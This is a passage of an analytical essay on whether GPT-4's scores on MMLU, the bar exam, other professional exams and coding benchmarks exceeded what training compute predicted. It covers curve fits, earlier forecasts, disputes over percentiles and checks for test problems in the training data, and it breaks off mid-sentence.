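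Error rates understate progress when models score near chance. A model that guesses gets 75% wrong, so moving from 75% to 70% is a sign of real knowledge but looks like a tiny improvement. Extrapolations from error rates can also be wrong because of bad inputs. A reader of *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, a post about other MMLU forecasts, plotted error rates against compute and concluded that reaching 93% accuracy would take about 41 times GPT-4's compute. The calculation paired GPT-3.5's error rate of 30% with GPT-3's compute of 3.14e23 FLOP. With GPT-3's own error rate of 56%, a line through GPT-3 and GPT-4 reaches 93% accuracy with only about seven times GPT-4's compute.

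### Two lines that give 90% and 72%

Loss is an extra source of error when its formula is in doubt, so it is worth fitting the scores to compute directly. To do this fairly, one has to correct for guessing at the bottom of the scale and for crowding at the top. First, rescale the score for guessing, as Finnveden did and as Epoch AI does before it combines multiple-choice benchmarks with others, here with a ceiling of 100%:

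p = (score − 25) / 75

Then take the log-odds, also called the logit:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is zero when p is 50%, and it has no upper or lower limit. A straight line in z against the logarithm of compute becomes an S-curve when converted back to scores. For the models with known or estimated compute, the values are:

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | p | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1e23 | 43.9% | 25% | −1.09 |
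| Gopher | 5.0e23 | 60.0% | 47% | −0.13 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8e23 | 67.6% | 57% | 0.27 |
| PaLM | 2.5e24 | 69.3% | 59% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 86.4% | 82% | 1.51 |

Compute rises eightfold from GPT-3 to PaLM, and z rises by 1.45. Compute rises slightly more than eightfold from PaLM to GPT-4, so extending the line takes z to 1.85, a score of 90%. GPT-4 scored more than three points lower, which is what the line would give for about 1.3e25 FLOP.

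If the line starts from Chinchilla instead, it is almost flat, because PaLM used 4.4 times as much compute as Chinchilla but its z is only 0.09 higher. Extended to GPT-4, this line predicts 72%, so the actual score of 86.4% looks like a jump of more than 14 points. Reaching that score on this line would take about 2e32 FLOP, nine million times GPT-4's estimated compute.

The two lines differ so much because Google trained PaLM on too little text. PaLM has almost eight times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but Google trained it on only about half as much text. The Chinchilla formula gives the two models nearly the same loss, and their MMLU scores are less than two points apart. The line through them therefore reflects both the benefit of more compute and the harm from using it badly, which almost cancel out.

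The line from GPT-3 to PaLM is the fairer of the two tests. Both models were trained on similarly little text for their size, so the line comes closer to isolating the effect of more compute. GPT-4 did slightly worse than this line predicts. Chinchilla stands out most, scoring 17 points above the line with less than twice GPT-3's compute.

But the line from GPT-3 to PaLM isn't a clean test either, because it may credit compute with too much of the gain. PaLM came out almost two years after GPT-3, and part of its higher score probably reflects better training data or other improvements. Gopher shows how much these could matter. DeepMind trained it on the same number of tokens as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, with 1.6 times the compute, and it scored 16 points higher.

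Gopher and PaLM are more comparable, since they came out four months apart and both had about one token per parameter. The line through their scores gives 80% for GPT-4, six points below its actual score. GPT-4 probably had a much better balance between parameters and training text than either model, which could explain this modest excess. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher but scored 7.6 points higher, mostly because of its better balance.

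A better comparison for a well-balanced GPT-4 therefore starts from Chinchilla and borrows the slope from a pair of models that used compute alike:

| How the line is drawn | Prediction for GPT-4 | GPT-4's 86.4% compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| through Chinchilla and PaLM | 72% | 15 points above |
| through Gopher and PaLM | 80% | 6 points above |
| from Chinchilla, with the slope from Gopher to PaLM | 85% | 1 point above |
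| through GPT-3 and PaLM | 90% | 3 points below |
| from Chinchilla, with the slope from GPT-3 to PaLM | 96% | 9 points below |

The third row seems the most reasonable, because it starts from an efficient model and takes its slope from two models of about the same age. Its prediction almost exactly matches GPT-4's score, but that is a reason not to rely on it too heavily, since anyone drawing these lines today knows the score and could choose a line that fits. Only the first row can be ruled out with some confidence.

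### The shape of the curve matters as much

Even with the same two models, GPT-3 and PaLM, the prediction depends on the type of curve. A straight line in the raw score, with no correction for guessing or for the ceiling, gives 95%. The S-curve gives 90% with a ceiling of 100%. With a ceiling of 95%, it gives 87%, close to GPT-4's actual score. A power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by the same fraction, gives 83%.

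GPT-4 either fell almost nine points short of the prediction or exceeded it by three, depending on which of the four shapes is assumed for the trend, and two data points are too few to settle that. The straight line is the least defensible because it would soon pass 100%. Neither the S-curve nor the power law is clearly better. Caballero and colleagues found that formulas built from power laws usually extrapolate better than S-curves, but their formula also has bends, and two models are too few to locate them.

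The compute estimate adds a little more uncertainty. On the S-curve through GPT-3 and PaLM, the predicted score is 85% if OpenAI used half the estimated compute and 93% if it used twice as much. At half the estimated compute, GPT-4's score would be slightly above the prediction instead of below it.

McAleese forecast 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, a difference of 0.54 in z. On the same curves, a gain of that size takes about twice as much compute with the slope from GPT-3 to PaLM, and five to six times as much with the slope from Gopher to PaLM. His forecast assumed about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI probably used, so one should expect an error of about seven points from that alone.

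### Forecasts of the score by date

Most of the other MMLU forecasts predicted the best score as of a certain date, rather than the score expected from a given amount of compute. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Its forecasters expected a record of 57% by June 2022, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, and the actual record was about 68%.

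In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast for 30 June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He and his research group spent an hour on it. The highest score at the time was Chinchilla's 67.5%, and he estimated that scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematics and science, did much better than Chinchilla on the scientific subjects. A model that combined the strengths of both would score about 74.2%, so he used that as his starting point instead of 67.5%.

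He then estimated how far the score could rise in a year. Further easy improvements might raise it five points to 79%. At the historical rate of progress it would reach 89%, or 85% if progress slowed by a quarter. He also gave an 18% chance that nobody would publish a record-setting language model that year. His final median forecast was 82%, with the middle half of his probability distribution between 77% and 89%.

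Metaculus, another forecasting site, used the same conditions as Hypermind. According to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a score counted if a developer officially reported it by the deadline, whether or not the public could use the model. Developers could use any amount of compute but couldn't train the model specifically on MMLU data.

| Forecaster | Median for 30 June 2023 | Difference from GPT-4's 86.4% |
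|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, summer 2022 | 72.5% | 14 points too low |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 82% | 4 points too low |
| Metaculus, summer 2022 | about 83% | 3 points too low |

GPT-4's score was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, which is ordinary, since one outcome in three should be at least that high if he was well calibrated. The score was far outside the range the Hypermind forecasters had thought likely. In July 2022, Steinhardt had already called their median too low because it was below what combining two existing models could achieve.

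Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a community median of 86.61%, with the middle half of forecasts between 85.59% and 87.92%. This forecast looks much better than the 2022 median of about 83%, but the page gives no date for it, and the range is so narrow that forecasters had almost certainly seen GPT-4's result. The 2022 median shows what they expected beforehand.

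In another tournament in 2022, participants predicted the best MMLU score in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists gave the eventual outcome a 25% probability, while superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) gave it only 7.2%. Forecasters generally underestimated how soon high scores would arrive, some of them badly.

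None of this shows that GPT-4 was unusually good for its compute. Predicting the record score on a given date requires guessing how much compute the largest developer will use, how well it will use it, and when it will publish. A wrong guess about any of these produces a surprise. The Hypermind forecasts closed in August 2022, the month OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with about eight times PaLM's compute. The forecasters had no public information about that run. One Hypermind contestant did know GPT-4's score months in advance, and skipped the MMLU question for that reason.

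If OpenAI had waited until July 2023 to publish GPT-4's score, it would have come too late to count, even with the same model and compute. The record would have been Flan-PaLM's 75.2%, unless PaLM 2, which Google announced in May, had beaten it. Steinhardt's forecast would then have looked too optimistic, and Hypermind's might have looked fairly accurate.

The surprises of June 2022 and 2023 had different causes. Chinchilla set the earlier record with less than twice GPT-3's compute, so DeepMind had got much more out of each operation. GPT-4 did use much more compute, and Steinhardt later concluded that scaling up had produced most of the gain. OpenAI measured the 86.4% with ordinary five-example prompting, without asking the model to reason step by step or letting it look anything up, two improvements that he had thought might contribute.

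MMLU scores from newer models would add little evidence on whether GPT-4 beat the trend, because the benchmark is now saturated. The best current models score so close to the maximum that the gaps between them may reflect faulty questions or small differences in testing as much as ability. Adding them to the chart would help show where the ceiling is, but not how steeply scores should have risen with compute between PaLM and GPT-4.

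## The bar exam and other professional exams

The best-known evidence that GPT-4 was a leap is its result on the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers in the United States. OpenAI placed GPT-4 around the top tenth of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth. GPT-4 answered many more questions correctly, but percentiles exaggerate the gain, and the top-tenth figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with an unusually weak group of candidates. There was no trend relating compute to scores on this exam, so it is unknown whether the gain was larger than expected from GPT-4's compute.

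### Large gains on some exams and none on others

OpenAI published 34 results on exams and contests written for people. It used the tuned version of GPT-4 and didn't train it specifically for these exams. The table shows a selection, with percentiles (the share of human candidates who score lower) in brackets.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
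| LSAT, for admission to law school | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Quantitative, for admission to graduate school | 147 of 170 (about 25th) | 163 of 170 (about 80th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st to 33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th to 100th) |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP English Literature, for high-school students | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) |
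| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 of 150 (10th to 19th) | 30 of 150 (6th to 12th) |

GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on eight of the 34 exams. GPT-3.5 already had the top mark on three of these. Another three were the GRE writing test and two AP English exams. Martínez (2024) pointed out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the lack of improvement on these writing exams makes the bar result more surprising, because half of the bar exam is written answers. The bar exam also had the largest percentile gain, 80 points, compared with about 67 for the biology olympiad and 48 for the LSAT.

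Other researchers found similar gains in medicine. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* reports that on three sittings of the German medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5 answered 58% of 937 questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 85%. The students averaged 76%. *Evaluating the competency of ChatGPT in MRCP Part 1*, which reviews British postgraduate medical exams, gives average scores of 56% for GPT-3.5 and 76% for GPT-4, though GPT-4 took two more exams. GPT-3.5 was on average only five points below the pass mark, so a gain of 20 percentage points was enough to go from failing eight of nine exams to passing nine of eleven.

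Testing whether these gains beat a compute trend would require scores from several earlier models with known training compute. OpenAI gave scores for only one earlier model, GPT-3.5, and never disclosed its compute. Even if it had, a line through two points fits both exactly, so the scores couldn't show whether GPT-4 was above the trend.

### The nearest thing to a trend

Two law professors, Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, came closest to providing a trend. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, published in December 2022, they tested GPT-3.5 on a practice version of the exam's multiple-choice part, which has 200 questions and counts for half of the total score. A typical question describes a dispute and asks how the law applies. In one, a man sues a railroad after a train hits his car, and the candidate has to decide whether a neighbour who wasn't there that day may testify that the train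 always sounds its whistle.

GPT-3.5 answered 42% to 46% of the questions correctly with most prompts. It did better when asked to rank its three best choices, and reached 50.3% with the best settings. Guessing gives 25%, human candidates average 68%, and around 60% is enough to pass in many states if the written answers are adequate.

In a revised version of their paper, Bommarito and Katz added older and smaller OpenAI models. Two of these did no better than guessing, and text-davinci-001, which they treat as GPT-3, scored 33.8%. Bommarito and Katz expected a model to match or exceed human candidates within one or two generations, and thought it quite possible that one would pass within "0-18 months".

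GPT-4 came out eleven weeks later. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, reported results from an early version of it, which they had compared with the older models on a newer practice exam:

| Model | Correct answers, multiple-choice part |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 8.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 22.8% |
| text-babbage-001 | 23.9% |
| text-davinci-001 | 34.2% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 45.1% |
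| ChatGPT, early version | 49.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% |
| Average human candidate | 68.0% |

GPT-3.5's score here is lower than the earlier 50.3% because this score is an average over all prompts and settings instead of the best result. The practice exam was also different. GPT-4 beat the average candidate in five of the seven subjects, including contracts, where it scored 88%, but scored lower than the average candidate in torts and constitutional law.

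The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, noted the day after GPT-4's release that the low end of the 0-to-18-month forecast had proved accurate. That doesn't show that GPT-4 was on a trend, because the professors based the forecast partly on "anecdotal evidence" about GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training four months before they published. The forecast was also wide enough to fit either steady or sudden improvement.

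Extending the trend in the scores themselves underpredicts GPT-4's result. The score rises by 11 points from text-davinci-001 to GPT-3.5, so another step of the same size would take GPT-4 to 56%. An equal step in log-odds, corrected for guessing as in the MMLU calculations, would take it to 62%. GPT-4 scored 14 points higher than that, which looks like a break in the trend. But the same log-odds calculation on MMLU, stepping from GPT-3's 43.9% to GPT-3.5's 70.0%, predicts 90% for GPT-4, almost four points above its actual score.

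This contradiction is a good reason not to trust either extrapolation. Both treat each new model as one equal step, though the increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 is unknown and may have been much smaller than that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The two tests also used different versions of GPT-3, and text-davinci-001 scored so close to chance on the bar exam that its score is little help in predicting how fast later models should improve. Models with known compute, such as Chinchilla and PaLM, would have been more useful, but both bar exam papers covered only OpenAI's models.

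The series also doesn't continue usefully after GPT-4. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's next main model, answered 15 of 20 sample questions correctly (75%). With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 53% to 89%.

### How percentiles magnify the gain

Katz and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT the written parts of the exam, and two of the researchers graded the answers. The points add up as follows:

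| Part of the exam | Maximum | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 116 | 157 |
| Essays | 120 | 60 | 84 |
| Practical writing tasks | 80 | 37 | 56 |
| Total | 400 | 213 | 297 |

OpenAI's total of 298 is one point higher, apparently because it counts 158 for the multiple-choice part. ChatGPT's 213 matches the score OpenAI lists for "GPT-3.5", so that name very probably refers to ChatGPT on this exam.

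The multiple-choice part shows how a rise in correct answers turns into a much larger rise in percentile:

1. ChatGPT got about 98 of the 200 questions right and GPT-4 about 151, a gain of 53 questions, or 26.5 percentage points.
2. The examiners convert the number of correct answers to a scaled score. ChatGPT's is 116 and GPT-4's is 158, on Martínez's figures.
3. People taking the exam for the first time average 143.8. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is about 17.5, working backwards from Martínez's percentile table. ChatGPT is therefore 1.6 standard deviations below the average, and GPT-4 is 0.8 above it.
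4. If scores follow a bell curve, about 6% of first-time candidates score below 116 and 79% score below 158.

GPT-4 gained 26.5 percentage points in correct answers over ChatGPT, and 73 percentile points. The percentile rose so much because most candidates score near the average, and GPT-4 moved from below almost all of them to above them. Another gain of 42 scaled points would take GPT-4 to the maximum of 200, but its percentile could rise by only 21 points, because 21% of candidates are ahead of it. Percentile can therefore jump even when models improve at a steady pace, and the same improvement can barely change it once a model is ahead of most candidates.

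Martínez found a similar effect from changing the prompt rather than the model. When he simply asked GPT-4 to answer the question, it got 70.9% right. When he included worked examples and told it that it was taking the bar exam, it got 79.5% right, or about 17 more questions. Among July candidates, these scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles.

### Which candidates GPT-4 beat

Unlike the raw score of 298, the 90th percentile depends on how other candidates scored. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, looked for the source of that percentile and found none in OpenAI's report, although the report explains how OpenAI worked out the percentiles for the other exams. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles for total scores.

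In a footnote to their March 2023 draft, Katz and colleagues put GPT-4 "approaching the 90th percentile" and ChatGPT below the 10th, based on a chart from a recent exam. The GPT-4 figure matches a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, on which a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. February is an odd choice because many of the candidates failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score was about 264 in the February chart, compared with 282 in a July one.

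Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with three other groups. The first was July candidates, whose scores also come from an Illinois chart. The second was first-time candidates. About 23% of July candidates nationally are repeating the exam, so he estimated first-time candidates' scores from national averages, assuming a bell curve. For the third, he removed everyone with a total below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 with people who could become lawyers.

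| Comparison group | ChatGPT, total | GPT-4, total | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, written parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 2nd | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 0th | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row can be calculated from the one above it. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4, so GPT-4 beats (62 − 31) / 69, or 45%, of the 69% who pass. Martínez's abstract gives 48%, but his table lists that figure for a score of 300, so 45% seems to be the right figure for 298. Later papers, such as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), have used the lower numbers.

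OpenAI's claim was about "test takers", so the natural comparison is with July or first-time candidates, among whom GPT-4 falls somewhere between the 60th and 70th percentiles. Comparing it only with people who passed is the harshest choice and doesn't test that claim.

The correction also lowers ChatGPT's rank. OpenAI's "about 10th" probably comes from the footnote's "below the 10th", and Martínez's estimates are all at the 2nd percentile or lower. The gain is therefore still 67 percentile points among July candidates and 60 among first-time candidates, compared with OpenAI's 80. Martínez thought the improvement was still impressive, perhaps even more so because ChatGPT started so low. His paper weakens the claim that GPT-4 outperformed nine in ten would-be lawyers much more than the claim that it was far better than its predecessor.

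Katz and Bommarito rejected his conclusion and stood by the 90th percentile, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called that figure conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. They also planned to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. Both sides agreed that the lack of published score distributions makes any percentile uncertain.

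Neither reason answers the objection about February. Weaker candidates after the pandemic would raise GPT-4's percentile in July as well, and the Illinois July chart Martínez used is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. Leaving out a few high essay scores may have made the 297 a little too low, but the February group still isn't representative because it includes so many repeat candidates.

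### How far to trust the written scores

The written half of the result is less reliable. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%, but his paper includes no such check of the written answers. He objected to the researchers' grading of those answers for three reasons. They compared GPT-4's answers with the state of Maryland's published "good" answers, whose scores are unknown, instead of using the official marking guide. They had no reported training as bar exam graders. And they knew at first which answers came from GPT-4, whereas official graders mark anonymous essays and first practise on 30 of them until their scores agree.

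Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't reproduce the official process. They said they tried to mark conservatively, and that colleagues who looked at selected answers gave the same or higher scores. They also made the task slightly easier by giving GPT-4 each part of a question separately, after finding that this produced more detailed answers.

A small grading error would lower GPT-4's percentile substantially but hardly threaten its pass. Martínez calculated that if the written score was nine points too high, GPT-4's rank on the written parts would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile among July candidates. With 158 points from multiple choice, GPT-4 needed 112 of the 200 written points to reach 270, and the researchers gave it 140.

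### Whether human feedback caused the jump

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities come mainly from the first stage of training, before the model was tuned with human feedback. In its comparison, GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions before and after this tuning. If GPT-4's exam scores had risen because OpenAI had become better at tuning, the link between those scores and training compute would be weaker.

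The results for older models support the same conclusion. Text-davinci-003 and the early ChatGPT, two GPT-3.5 models with different tuning, scored only four percentage points apart on the bar exam's multiple-choice part. GPT-4 scored 26.5 points above the better of the two. Bommarito and Katz also trained GPT-3.5 further on 200 simulated exam questions, and all six resulting models did worse than the original. This is only weak evidence about human feedback, because it was a different kind of tuning and used very little data.

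OpenAI's comparison doesn't cover written answers, though, which account for 43 of the 84 points GPT-4 gained over ChatGPT. Tuning is more likely to matter there, because graders reward clear answers that keep to the question, and human feedback trains a model to produce answers people prefer. ChatGPT lost marks partly by discussing rules of evidence that the question hadn't asked about. But ChatGPT was tuned with human feedback too, so tuning explains the difference only if OpenAI had improved its method between the two models. The unchanged scores on GRE Writing and the two AP English exams don't suggest a general improvement in writing.

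## Coding scores and the problem of test questions in the training data

GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 26.2% for PaLM. We can't predict GPT-4's score from training compute alone, because programming scores depend heavily on how much code a model was trained on. GPT-4 had also memorised some older competition problems. Its lead over GPT-3.5 mostly remains after checks for memorisation, but both models did so badly on new competition problems that there was little lead to measure.

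### Short functions, interview questions and contests

HumanEval is OpenAI's own coding test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote its problems by hand because they had trained their models on much of GitHub, a code-sharing website that already held solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a short description. Codex, the model introduced in the same paper, succeeded in 90% of attempts at a problem that asks for a function to add 1 to every number in a list. It succeeded about once in 200 attempts at another that asks for code to undo a scrambling of letters in groups of three.

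A model's usual score, called pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests for a problem, averaged over the problems. Researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. They generate n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100, so scores are comparable only when they allow the same number of attempts.

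Extra attempts also help explain the best earlier result that OpenAI listed, 65.8%. It came from CodeT, a method in which GPT-3.5 writes several programs and some tests, and the tests help choose which program to submit. GPT-4 scored only about one point higher without this method. CodeT could therefore close nearly all of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval, though GPT-4 would presumably have gained from it too.

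OpenAI also tested both models on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and Codeforces, which holds programming contests. Their problems are short and self-contained, like HumanEval's, while METR's later measure includes longer software tasks.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
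| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

GPT-4 solved about 2.6 times as many easy and medium LeetCode problems as GPT-3.5. It solved three hard problems, which is too few to conclude much.

Both Codeforces ratings are in the bottom 5% of human competitors. OpenAI ran each model on ten recent contests of about six problems, with ten attempts per problem, and calculated the rating it would settle at if it kept performing the same way. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing, which counts as a rating of zero and lowers the average. The highest ratings in a single contest were about 1,300 for GPT-4 and 1,000 for GPT-3.5.

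### How much code a model has seen

OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3 models of up to 12 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens of code. The largest Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, while the GPT-3 model of the same size solved none. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the code training took 7.2e21 FLOP, or about 2.9e22 including the original GPT-3 training. PaLM has 45 times as many parameters as the largest Codex and took almost 90 times as much total compute, but it solved slightly fewer problems.

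Codex's earlier training on ordinary text seems to have helped little. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from GPT-3 instead of an untrained network didn't improve results, although it made training converge faster. They also tested GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters whose training text was 8% GitHub code. It solved 11.4% of the problems, roughly as many as a version of Codex with a twentieth of the parameters.

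Google's models show the same pattern. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that PaLM-Coder, a version of PaLM that Google tuned on code, scored 36%, ten points above PaLM itself. *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks* (2022) reports that a PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters, but seven times as much Python training, beat PaLM-Coder by 91.5% to 88.4% when each had 100 attempts.

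A line through PaLM can therefore give very different predictions for GPT-4, depending on the other model used to draw it. The next table shows predictions from straight lines of HumanEval score against the logarithm of training compute, using 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4. The figures are simple arithmetic, and the third row excludes the compute used to tune PaLM-Coder.

| Line drawn through | Prediction for GPT-4 |
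|---|---|
| Codex and PaLM | 25% |
| GPT-3 with 12 billion parameters, and PaLM | 38% |
| Codex and PaLM-Coder | 39% |
| full-size GPT-3, if it also solved none, and PaLM | 53% |

GPT-4 beat all of these predictions, by 14 to 42 points, but that isn't good evidence of a break. The line from Codex to PaLM slopes downwards, which would imply that extra compute makes models worse at programming. PaLM probably scored low for its compute because it had seen too little code, which would make any line through its score predict too low a score for GPT-4. A fair line would need earlier models trained on the same share of code as GPT-4, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed that share.

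Model size and training compute predict coding scores much better when the models are trained on the same data. Across the Codex models, HumanEval scores rose along a smooth S-curve as parameter count grew. Only OpenAI could plot such a curve for GPT-4.

### OpenAI's forecast and why outsiders couldn't check it

The formula for OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which it fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, was:

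−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

Here a problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants (this k is unrelated to the one in pass@k). The left side is zero if every attempt succeeds, and it grows as pass rates fall. Suppose it equals 3 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 5%. If k were 0.1, a thousand times more compute would halve it to 1.5, and the typical pass rate would rise to 22%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its constants.

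Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives more weight to the problems a model solves least often. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 50%, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to 30%. OpenAI therefore forecast a different quantity from the 67.0% in its benchmark table.

OpenAI registered the forecast before GPT-4's training finished, using only information from before it started. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The method only works on problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. The forecast therefore didn't test whether GPT-4 had suddenly become able to solve the hardest problems.

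OpenAI's chart covers only the third-easiest group of problems, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says, without showing the results, that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, apart from the shortfall on the easiest problems. Outsiders could measure GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval, but to compare them with the predictions they would have needed either the constants or the smaller models' results, along with a list of the problems in each group and GPT-4's actual compute.

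This is still the most direct evidence that compute predicted GPT-4's programming ability, because the smaller models presumably shared its methods and kind of data. But the forecast doesn't rule out memorisation. If copies of the test problems were in the training data, the smaller models may have learned from them too, and the curve could still have been accurate. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict, such as performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

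### Old contest problems and new ones

Contest problems are useful for detecting memorisation because they have dates. GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021, so GPT-4 should do worse on later problems if it was relying on memory. In March 2023, Horace He posted on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the dates made no difference, all ten successes would fall on the older problems only about once in 185,000 times.

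In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that GPT-4 regularly solved easy coding problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. They considered it unlikely that the newer problems were simply harder, because the drop was so sudden. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link.

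Memorization didn't inflate the Codeforces rating that OpenAI published, because OpenAI used recent contests. It therefore doesn't explain GPT-4's lead of 132 rating points over GPT-3.5, although both models rated very low. Horace He's result can't show how much of the lead remains, because he reported no results for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 solved none of the new problems, so it couldn't have been ahead on them.

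Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, compared both models on a much larger scale. Each model wrote one program for each of 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. The researchers tested whether programs did better on problems whose names appeared more often on GitHub, after controlling for difficulty. A model that works out each solution itself should not do better on a problem just because many people have posted it.

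For the older problems, GPT-4's odds of passing a test rose by 4.5% with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions. There was no such link for the newer problems. For GPT-3.5, the increase on older problems was 2.5%. Both effects are small, since a 4.5% increase in odds raises a pass rate of 50% to only about 51%. They are strong evidence that memory helped, but they don't suggest that it explains most of the older successes.

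GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at every level of difficulty, both before and after the cutoff, so memorization doesn't explain all of its lead. It may explain some of the lead on older problems, because GPT-4's results were more strongly linked with GitHub than GPT-3.5's. The researchers measured the share of tests passed. A program can pass many tests and still fail the problem, so their result doesn't mean that GPT-4 fully solved many new problems. They also warn that they can't rule out other differences between old and new problems.

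The lead disappeared on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 puzzles published after the cutoff. For the older puzzles, GPT-4's odds of success rose by 48% with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a puzzle's GitHub mentions. Roberts and colleagues asked for the final answer without letting the models write code, which makes a new puzzle very hard but leaves a memorised one easy.

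### What overlap did to the HumanEval score

OpenAI released all of HumanEval in July 2021, about two months before GPT-4's training cutoff, so the benchmark has no problems from after the cutoff to use as a comparison. Instead, OpenAI searched the training data for the problems. It removed spaces and symbols from the text, took three random 50-character pieces from each problem, and counted the problem as contaminated if any piece appeared in the training data.

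About 25% of the problems had a match in the training data. GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the rest, compared with 67.0% overall, which implies about 71% on the matching problems. With only about 41 matching problems, that difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI gave no separate score for GPT-3.5 on the problems without a match. If GPT-3.5 scored the same on them as it did overall (48.1%), excluding the matching problems reduces GPT-4's lead only from 18.9 points to 17.5.

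Narayanan and Kapoor called the check "superficial and sloppy", because changing the names or numbers in a problem would hide a match. They suggested measuring how similar two texts are instead of looking for identical pieces. The check could also miss a programming solution that someone had posted without the question, because OpenAI compared questions with the training data but ignored answers. OpenAI acknowledged that its method could miss copies and wrongly flag problems.

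The same check found no matches for the LeetCode problems and little effect on most of the professional exams. If the check is reliable, none of GPT-4's lead on LeetCode, 55 solved problems to 20, came from test questions in its training data.

### Stricter tests of the same problems

An incorrect program can also get credit if the tests are too easy. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found that HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. In one problem, a function has to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result into a form that doesn't keep its order, and it still passed all the original tests.

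Their stricter version, HumanEval+, has about 764 tests per problem. They generated the tests in three steps:

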